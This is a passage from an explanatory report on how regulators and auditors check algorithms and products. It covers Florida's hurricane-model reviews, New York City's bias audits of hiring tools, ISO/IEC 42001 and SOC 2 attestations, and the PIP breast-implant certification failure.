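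Florida's timetable would work less well for models that are retrained often. Suppose a vendor retrains a roof-condition score every month, and each time the expected loss in a few ZIP codes moves by 3%. Under Florida's rules for unapproved differences, the model would be suspended every month. A regulator could instead approve limits in advance, let the vendor retrain within them, and rerun a fixed set of test cases after each change. Only a change outside the limits would need a full review.

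Changes to a neural network would also be harder to explain. Florida requires vendors to report how much each changed component affected estimated statewide losses, with a map by county. A vendor can do this when it replaces only its wind formula. Retraining a neural network can change millions of parameters at once, and the vendor may be able to report only the total effect.

Hurricane modellers also share much of their science. They use the same storm records and agree that stronger winds do more damage. A model that predicts which job applicants will succeed has no comparable theory behind it, so inspectors would have fewer grounds for calling a result illogical. But many machine-learning models make predictions that can be checked against outcomes within months. For those, a regulator might learn more from pooled outcomes than from sending 11 experts to read the code, especially if it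 had hundreds of models to review instead of six.

The Commission has begun to address AI in hurricane models with a new standard, G-3, which requires vendors to document their AI policy, the kinds of AI models they use, how they trained them and how they measure their effectiveness. G-3 sets no minimum performance for the AI models, but the hurricane model as a whole must still meet the other standards. Vendors will show the detailed evidence only to the Professional Team and in the closed meeting, so the public will see little more than a vendor's statement that it complies.

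A vendor that builds on another company's AI model may not be able to show the Commission everything, because the rules for the closed meeting exclude material that the vendor's contracts with third parties forbid it to disclose. The first site visits under the new standard begin in January 2027.

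## New York City's hiring law: compulsory independent bias audits

New York City relies on private auditors to test hiring tools, unlike Florida, which hires its own inspectors for hurricane models. Since July 2023, the city's employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

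The law puts the duty on employers because most of them lease their hiring tools from software companies based elsewhere, over which the city has no power. An auditor can calculate the required figures without the vendor's code, knowing only who applied, their race and sex, and how the tool scored or sorted them.

### What employers have to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give a candidate a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. It applies only to hiring and promotion, and only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any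 other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a vendor's résumé score (40%), a written test (30%) and an interview (30%). The law covers the score. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the score, although the vendor's model hasn't changed.

Employers must "ensure a bias audit was done", according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but the vendor can arrange it. An auditor isn't independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also isn't independent if, during the audit, it has an employment relationship with the vendor or an employer using the tool, or a significant financial interest in either company. The rules set no professional qualifications for auditors, and employers or vendors usually choose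 and pay them.

The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown, and when the employer began using the tool. It doesn't have to name the version tested. Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use a tool. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year.

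### A ratio without a pass mark

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}}$$

In an example from the rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, which can produce 23 ratios in all.

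US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum. In another example from the rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The employer might still violate other discrimination laws, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the city's human rights commission enforce.

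For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can miss the decision that matters to applicants, because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

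### How pooled data can hide one employer's results

Many employers use the same tool, and an auditor can combine their data. Suppose two employers have the following results.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 540 of 1,100 (49%) | 520 of 1,100 (47%) | 0.96 |

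A woman applying to employer B would see a ratio of 0.96 on its website, although B selects women at half the rate of men. B has little effect on the pooled ratio because employer A has ten times as many applicants. Even if B had selected no women, the pooled ratio would be 0.93.

Pooling can also make fair results look biased. If one employer selects half of its 900 male applicants and half of its 100 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 100 men and a tenth of its 900 women, each has a ratio of 1.00. The pooled ratio is 0.30, because most of the women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate.

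Under the rules, an employer can rely on other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor the data from its own use. It can rely on test data, meaning anything other than records of real use, only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit.

| Employer's experience with the tool | Audit using other employers' data | Audit using test data |
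|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Six months, with too little data of its own | Allowed if it contributes its data | Allowed |
| Three years, with enough data of its own | Allowed if it contributes its data | Not allowed |

Employer B could therefore hand over its 200 records and lawfully publish the ratio of 0.96. The rules don't require the auditor to report B's results separately, or to say how much of the data came from B. The city could fix this by requiring each employer to publish its own figures beside the pooled ones, with a warning where the numbers are small.

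Pooling may explain why Gerchick and colleagues found many identical numbers in the audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted of tools from the vendor HireVue. They thought the audits probably drew on the same underlying analyses, but couldn't establish why. A job applicant would be even less able to tell whose hiring the numbers described.

### Employers that decide the law doesn't cover them

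To see how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shop or warehouse jobs. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

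The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might use one in a way the rules don't cover, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit with a disclaimer saying it didn't think the law covered its tool.

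The law's scope is so narrow that many tools would escape it even if every employer applied the definition honestly. Employers also decide for themselves whether the definition covers them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes. Whether a score outweighs an interview depends on internal practice that outsiders can't see, and an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. A broader definition would address the narrow scope, and the city could limit employers' discretion by making them list all their screening tools and explain any exemption they claim. Wright and colleagues would define coverage by the tool's purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks job seekers would count. This would help with both problems, since employers would have less to interpret.

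The law sets no pass mark, which gives employers another reason not to publish their audits. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the law but has also given evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors, several of whom said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8, as one would expect if employers were withholding bad results.

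A larger collection of audits suggests that the withholding is less thorough. Gerchick and colleagues gathered all 116 published audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because one audit can contain 23 ratios and a few low ones can be spread over many audits. Still, many companies published unflattering numbers. The auditors' accounts are good evidence that some employers hide their results, but nobody knows how many.

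### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Missing demographic data weakens the audits that employers do publish. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The auditor has to report how many applicants lack this data but leaves them out of the ratios.

To measure how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known members of the group, and *x* applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

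$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le\text{selection rate}\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.90. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 45 of 140 women (32%), and the ratio would be 0.64. If it had selected all 40 instead, women would have had a higher selection rate than men.

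On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely to hold, 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even the lower figure means that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak reassurance, though neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased. Auditors could help by reporting how often the tool selected applicants with missing data, which the rules don't require.

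An auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The required tests do not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

Test data can be worse than incomplete data. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores do not depend on an applicant's group, so such an audit would probably give a good result for any tool, however biased. The employer must disclose that it used test data, but applicants may not realise what that means.

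The city leaves much of the method to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can also leave out certain periods of data if the summary discloses this. The published audits rarely stated how much access the auditor had, and the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said they had difficulty getting the data they thought they needed.

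### Enforcement that waits for complaints

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints. But applicants rejected by a tool may never learn that one was used, especially if the employer decided it didn't have to tell them. Those who do suspect a problem have had trouble reporting it. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many employers comply.

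The Comptroller also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Both reviewed the same companies, so the difference probably comes from how carefully they checked. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the experts available at the city's technology office.

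These 17 are only potential violations, and some companies may account for more than one. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review couldn't identify employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of audits, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had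 found. The commitments should improve how DCWP handles the cases it sees, but they will do much less to help it find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves.

Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could enforce the law proactively and rarely did. The Comptroller's view is more persuasive, since DCWP had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints. DCWP's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

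DCWP may soon become stricter. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed the enforcement of existing laws in an autumn speech on AI. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. It is unclear whether any of this has yet led to penalties under Local Law 144.

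### The case for the law

Wright and colleagues criticise the law but credit it with creating a market for auditing hiring tools, in which Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors. One auditing firm has built software to automate the required tests, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by its staff, draws on that experience to suggest improvements for other cities and states. Wright and colleagues also expect the law to make employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Dropping the tools might reduce or increase discrimination, depending on how fair the human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require comparable figures for them.

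The public record is a stronger argument for the law. Outsiders previously had no comparable set of results for commercial hiring tools. The published audits let researchers find duplicated numbers, missing applicants and random test data, and DCWP and the Comptroller took the 32 companies they reviewed from the researchers' lists. But the record is hard to use because the city keeps no central collection and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. They propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place.

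Illinois does not require bias audits, but since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires written notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers will have a reason to test their tools, though they will not have to show applicants the results.

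## Management certificates and control reports: ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

New York's bias audits measure what a hiring tool does, though often badly. Elsewhere, a customer or regulator who asks a vendor for evidence is more likely to get a document about the vendor than about its model. This is often an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which states that the vendor manages its AI work according to an international standard, or a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's controls, mainly over data security. The vendor can send the same document to every customer without revealing its code or training data.

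### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation develops or uses AI. To be certified, a company must set objectives for its AI work, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The standard lists controls on matters such as data quality and documentation, and the company can leave one out if it explains why.

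ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how differently a model may treat two groups. A vendor could meet the standard with a poor lending model if staff had assessed the model's risks, managers had accepted them under the vendor's own rules, and the records showed this. The certificate covers a program much like an insurer's governance program, but run by the vendor and checked by an outside auditor.

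The vendor hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor mostly reads documents and judges the design of the management system. This takes one or two days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The certification body LRQA says in a note to its clients, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, that the auditor also reviews the proposed scope, the choice of controls and the connections with activities outside the scope. In Stage 2, which lasts one to three weeks, auditors interview staff and watch the procedures in use.

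A successful vendor gets a certificate valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. A surveillance audit is smaller than the original audit and samples parts of the system. If the vendor retrains its model every month, it could produce 36 versions before the certificate expires, and the auditors might look at the records of only a few.

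The certificate's scope statement, usually a sentence or two, names the activities and sites that the audit covered. A narrow scope is legitimate, since a vendor may want to certify one product line before the others. But a customer who sees only the standard's number on the vendor's website may assume the certificate covers everything the vendor sells.

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Certification bodies issue the certificates, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks their competence by inspecting their files and watching some of their audits. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others.

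The rules for certifiers came later than the AI standard itself. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The new rules cover, among other things, how long an audit should take and when to suspend a certificate, and ISO lets accreditation bodies use them as criteria. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from BSI, Britain's national standards body, they also set specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. Auditors who issued certificates before July 2025 had no published standard for this kind of audit to meet.

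The accreditation body examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the vendor's procedures, but nobody in this chain has to test the vendor's model independently. Accreditation makes it more likely that the audit followed the rules, but it doesn't broaden what the audit covers.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and an independent accounting firm must sign each report. The vendor's managers first describe their system and attest that its controls meet the institute's criteria. The accounting firm then tests that claim and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance.

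Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity requires processing to be complete and accurate, but "accurate" here means that the system did what its specification called for. A lending system that always applied the vendor's formula to the right applicant's data could pass even if the formula predicted defaults badly.

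A Type 1 report contains the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each test with its result. Suppose one control requires a manager to approve every change to the software. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would read the procedure and perhaps look at one approval. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 changes from the past year and look for the approval of each. If some are missing, the report lists an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for the lapse, so someone who reads only the opinion can miss the exception.

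Even a sample without exceptions leaves room for doubt. If 5% of all changes lacked approval, an auditor who picked 25 at random would find nothing wrong about 28% of the time:

$$0.95^{25}\approx 0.28$$

Many vendors run their software on another company's servers. A vendor's SOC 2 report can exclude that subcontractor and list only the controls the vendor assumes the subcontractor has. The reader then needs the subcontractor's report too. The vendor's report also lists controls that the customer must run, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave, and the auditor's opinion assumes that the customer runs them.

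### Reading both documents for a lending model

Suppose a bank uses version 5.2 of a vendor's lending model. When its supervisor asks what the bank knows about the model, the bank hands over an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report.

An accredited body issued the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2025. It covers "development and support of credit-scoring software at the Leeds office". A team in Kraków trained version 5.2, which the vendor released in August 2026. The supervisor can conclude that in March 2025 the Leeds office had procedures for managing AI risks, and that staff followed them in most of the cases the auditor looked at. It would make sense for the supervisor to ask for the latest surveillance report and the list of controls the vendor left out, and to ask whether the Kraków team follows the same procedures.

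The SOC 2 Type 2 report covers security and confidentiality from July 2025 to June 2026 and gives a clean opinion. Its test results show that 3 of 25 sampled software changes were not approved before release. The vendor made 200 changes that year, so around 24 may have lacked prior approval, and any of those could have altered the model. The report excludes the cloud provider. It also lists testing each new release among the bank's duties, which may be the most useful line in the document because the bank may have thought the report replaced that testing.

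| Supervisor's question | What the certificate establishes | What the SOC 2 report establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score predict defaults? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Does it treat groups of applicants fairly? | The vendor has a procedure for assessing effects on people; nothing about the result | Nothing |
| Does the vendor control changes to the model? | Leeds had a procedure in March 2025 | Usually, but 3 of 25 sampled changes lacked approval |
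| Are applicants' records secure? | Little | Good evidence for the year to June 2026, except at the cloud provider |
| Does the evidence cover version 5.2? | Only if Kraków follows the certified procedures | No |

A bank would learn more about a model's accuracy by comparing its past scores with actual defaults than by reading both the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the SOC 2 report. The documents are still worth having, because few customers could inspect a vendor's change records or access controls themselves. Three missing approvals are also a good reason for the bank to test the model more often.

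### Do certified companies perform better?

If well-run companies make better products, a certificate could predict results even when it contains no direct evidence about them. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a long record, but researchers have studied older management standards for decades.

Certified companies may do better because the standard improves them, or because better companies are more likely to seek a certificate (selection). A company deciding whether to adopt a standard needs to know how much each effect contributes, but a regulator who only wants to pick out good vendors can benefit from both.

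The most encouraging evidence comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a standard that required safety procedures but no particular injury rate. They used certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers, and US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones.

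To separate this selection from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 7 at a certified workplace and from 10 to 9 at its match, they would attribute a reduction of two injuries to certification. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. This method can't rule out that some companies sought the certificate as part of a wider safety drive that would have reduced injuries anyway.

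The safety certificate was a useful signal both because safer companies were more likely to get certified and because certification made companies safer. The first effect may weaken if regulators reward the certificate, since careless vendors will also get certified once they need one to sell to banks.

The safety result also applies only partly to AI. Injuries happen inside the certified workplace, where managers can usually learn of them quickly. A lending model's errors affect loan applicants at other companies, and the vendor may never learn who repaid, so it has less information to use in its procedures.

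Evidence on pollution is weaker. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US plants subject to air-pollution rules, 151 of them certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each plant was out of compliance. They first modelled which plants became certified, using factors such as size, inspections and past violations, then corrected for that choice when estimating the effect of certification. They concluded that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

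Before statistical correction, the difference seems to have been only about one percentage point, with certified plants out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. These figures are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all plants, only 4% of which were certified. If the gap was that small, most of the estimated effect comes from the correction. Certification might have improved the plants that chose it, but a regulator who knew only that a plant was certified would have learned almost nothing about its compliance.

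This fits the pattern of which plants chose to join. Those with perfect records and those that were always out of compliance were the least likely to do so, so the certificate didn't identify the best plants. The nine environmental regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of the standard, but one said that very few would give a certified plant "an auto pass". The researchers don't claim that the standard would still work if the government's own rules were weaker, which matters for AI vendors because regulators seldom inspect them.

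Other research on ISO 14001 is divided. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 studies that measured environmental results instead of asking managers about them. Excluding Potoski and Prakash's study, seven found an improvement, six found no significant difference, and two had mixed results. Four of the six that found no difference only compared averages in samples of 72 to 126 plants or companies, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. But the largest study on the list, which covered 7,899 US facilities, found no significant relationship either.

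The same paper adds new results for 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Moving from no certified sites to all sites certified was associated with about 16% lower energy use per unit of output in the same year. The paper also estimates that energy use carries over almost entirely from one year to the next. Taken literally, these two estimates imply that full certification would eventually cut energy use per unit by more than 99%, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

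Much of the remaining literature relies on the opinions of people with a stake in the certificate. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 papers and found that 81% measured environmental impact through perceptions and only 14% through databases of actual impacts. When the papers identified the respondents, they were usually environmental managers. Only nine papers followed companies over time. All 14 papers on regulatory compliance found a benefit, compared with two of the six on water pollution. A regulator who surveys certified AI vendors about the value of their certificates should expect similarly favorable answers.

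### When the report itself may be defective

Certificates and reports have value only if the auditors did the work. Delve is a US start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used "certification mills" that approved reports without proper checks. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes the writer as a former client. The allegations also cover certificates for ISO 27001, an information-security standard, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

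Delve denied the allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it attributed the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. The trade outlet Infinity Compliance reported that Delve's co-founder, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and said Delve only connects customers with independent auditors. The company compared itself to tax-preparation software and said it had never signed an audit report. In April it said someone posing as a customer had breached its systems.

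The reporting shows that Delve lost the trust of some partners and customers, but not that it fabricated reports. The Tech reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, and Inc. named three clients that were moving to rivals. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still referred to the matter as allegations.

Even if Delve's account of its role is true, it does not settle whether the reports were sound. The accounting firm that signs a SOC 2 report is responsible for its opinion, regardless of whose software gathered the evidence. A regulator can check that the firm has a licence and has passed the profession's peer review, and can compare reports from different vendors. Shared templates can explain identical descriptions of controls, but they explain much less well why companies of very different sizes would have identical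 test results.

A bank has its own reason to make these checks, since IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the liability.

### How regulators use these documents

Regulators have mostly treated certificates and SOC 2 reports as one input among several. In their 2023 guidance on third parties, which they plan to replace, the US bank agencies say that banks may review both and suggest that they consider whether the scope is relevant to the service they are buying. A bank that does this would find that a SOC 2 report doesn't cover a lending model's accuracy.

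The NAIC's bulletin is looser because it doesn't specify what an auditor's report should cover if an insurer accepts one in place of audit rights. An insurer could accept a SOC 2 report on a pricing model's vendor and still have no outside evidence about the prices the model produces.

A certificate cannot satisfy rules on outcomes, such as New York State's on discrimination in insurance pricing and New York City's on hiring audits.

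The American InsurTech Council proposed exempting vendors with certificates from the NAIC's vendor registry, but the exemption became unnecessary once the NAIC's draft made registration voluntary.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives some legal weight to management standards. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify, but the company would still have to show that it complies, and a certificate is only evidence of that. In the European Union, meeting certain official standards creates a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of those standards.

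## European product safety: notified bodies, from breast implants to the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but European law makes some outside assessments compulsory. Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker or a passenger lift in the European Union, a notified body, usually a private company, must assess it. A public authority in the body's home country checks that the body is competent, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Certificates are valid throughout the EU, so a French manufacturer can hire a German notified body.

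After the assessment, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it complies with EU law. Manufacturers of many simpler products can use the mark without outside assessment. If a notified body took part in checking production, its number appears beside the mark.

Depending on the product, the notified body may test a sample, read the design documents or audit the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking products. A French breast-implant fraud showed how little a quality-system audit can reveal about the product.

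### How the implant fraud went unnoticed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in France and hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sets out the history. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design documents and certified the design in March 2004. The design specified a silicone gel made by NuSil, but since October 2002 PIP had been filling many implants with a different, unapproved gel.

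The commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV Rheinland had told PIP's managers in advance when it would visit, and had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis. In its defence, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. It also says that PIP gave its auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and systematically hid the evidence of the unapproved one.

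The gap in PIP's purchasing records was harder to explain. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department several times between November 2004 and February 2009. Criminal investigators later established that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed six tonnes of gel.

TÜV argued in court that this comparison was more complicated than it sounds. PIP made several kinds of implant and bought other materials from NuSil, and an auditor would also have had to account for existing stocks and cancelled orders. Those complications could explain a mismatch over a month or two, but they do not explain a year without orders well.

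TÜV also had little information about how the implants performed in patients. It told the court, citing an official French report, that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, which was average for the industry, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. It added that, under the rules, notified bodies did not receive reports of ruptures. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that doctors had noticed abnormally high rupture rates.

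The French health products agency discovered the other gel when it inspected PIP on March 16 and 17, 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The health ministry advised women to have their implants removed as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

### What courts expected of the certifier

PIP had no money to compensate the women, so many of them sued TÜV. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body, and it answered in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

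The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law governs when patients can claim damages from them.

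This rule could reward a certifier for not looking, since one that examines little will rarely find evidence that obliges it to examine more. TÜV argued in France that it had to compare purchases with production only if it already had grounds for suspicion. The Cour de cassation disagreed because TÜV's auditors had acknowledged checking the purchasing department. It held that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious anomaly and enough on its own to justify an unannounced visit. The reasoning is persuasive on these facts, but an auditor who had never opened the purchasing records might have had a better defence.

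French courts took a decade to reach that point. The Toulon court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision, and the Cour de cassation quashed the reversal in 2018, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In separate cases, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence confirmed TÜV's liability in February 2021. It accepted claims from 13,456 women but rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not prove they had received the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). Three months later, the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in a case involving some 2,700 women.

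The Aix court ordered TÜV to pay each woman €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021), or about €40 million in total. In 2023, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). If all 13,456 women received that much, TÜV would owe more than €220 million.

In May 2023, the Cour de cassation ruled on several of these cases together. It upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, but found that the Aix judgment contradicted itself about the period for which TÜV was responsible. The Aix court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and, by the Aix court's own account, TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. Women who received implants before that audit may therefore find it harder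 to show that TÜV's failure harmed them. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the ruling had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, while TÜV emphasised that it had quashed all or part of the earlier judgments, and both descriptions are partly right. The Cour de cassation sent the cases to the appeal court in Lyon, and it is unclear how much TÜV will have to pay.

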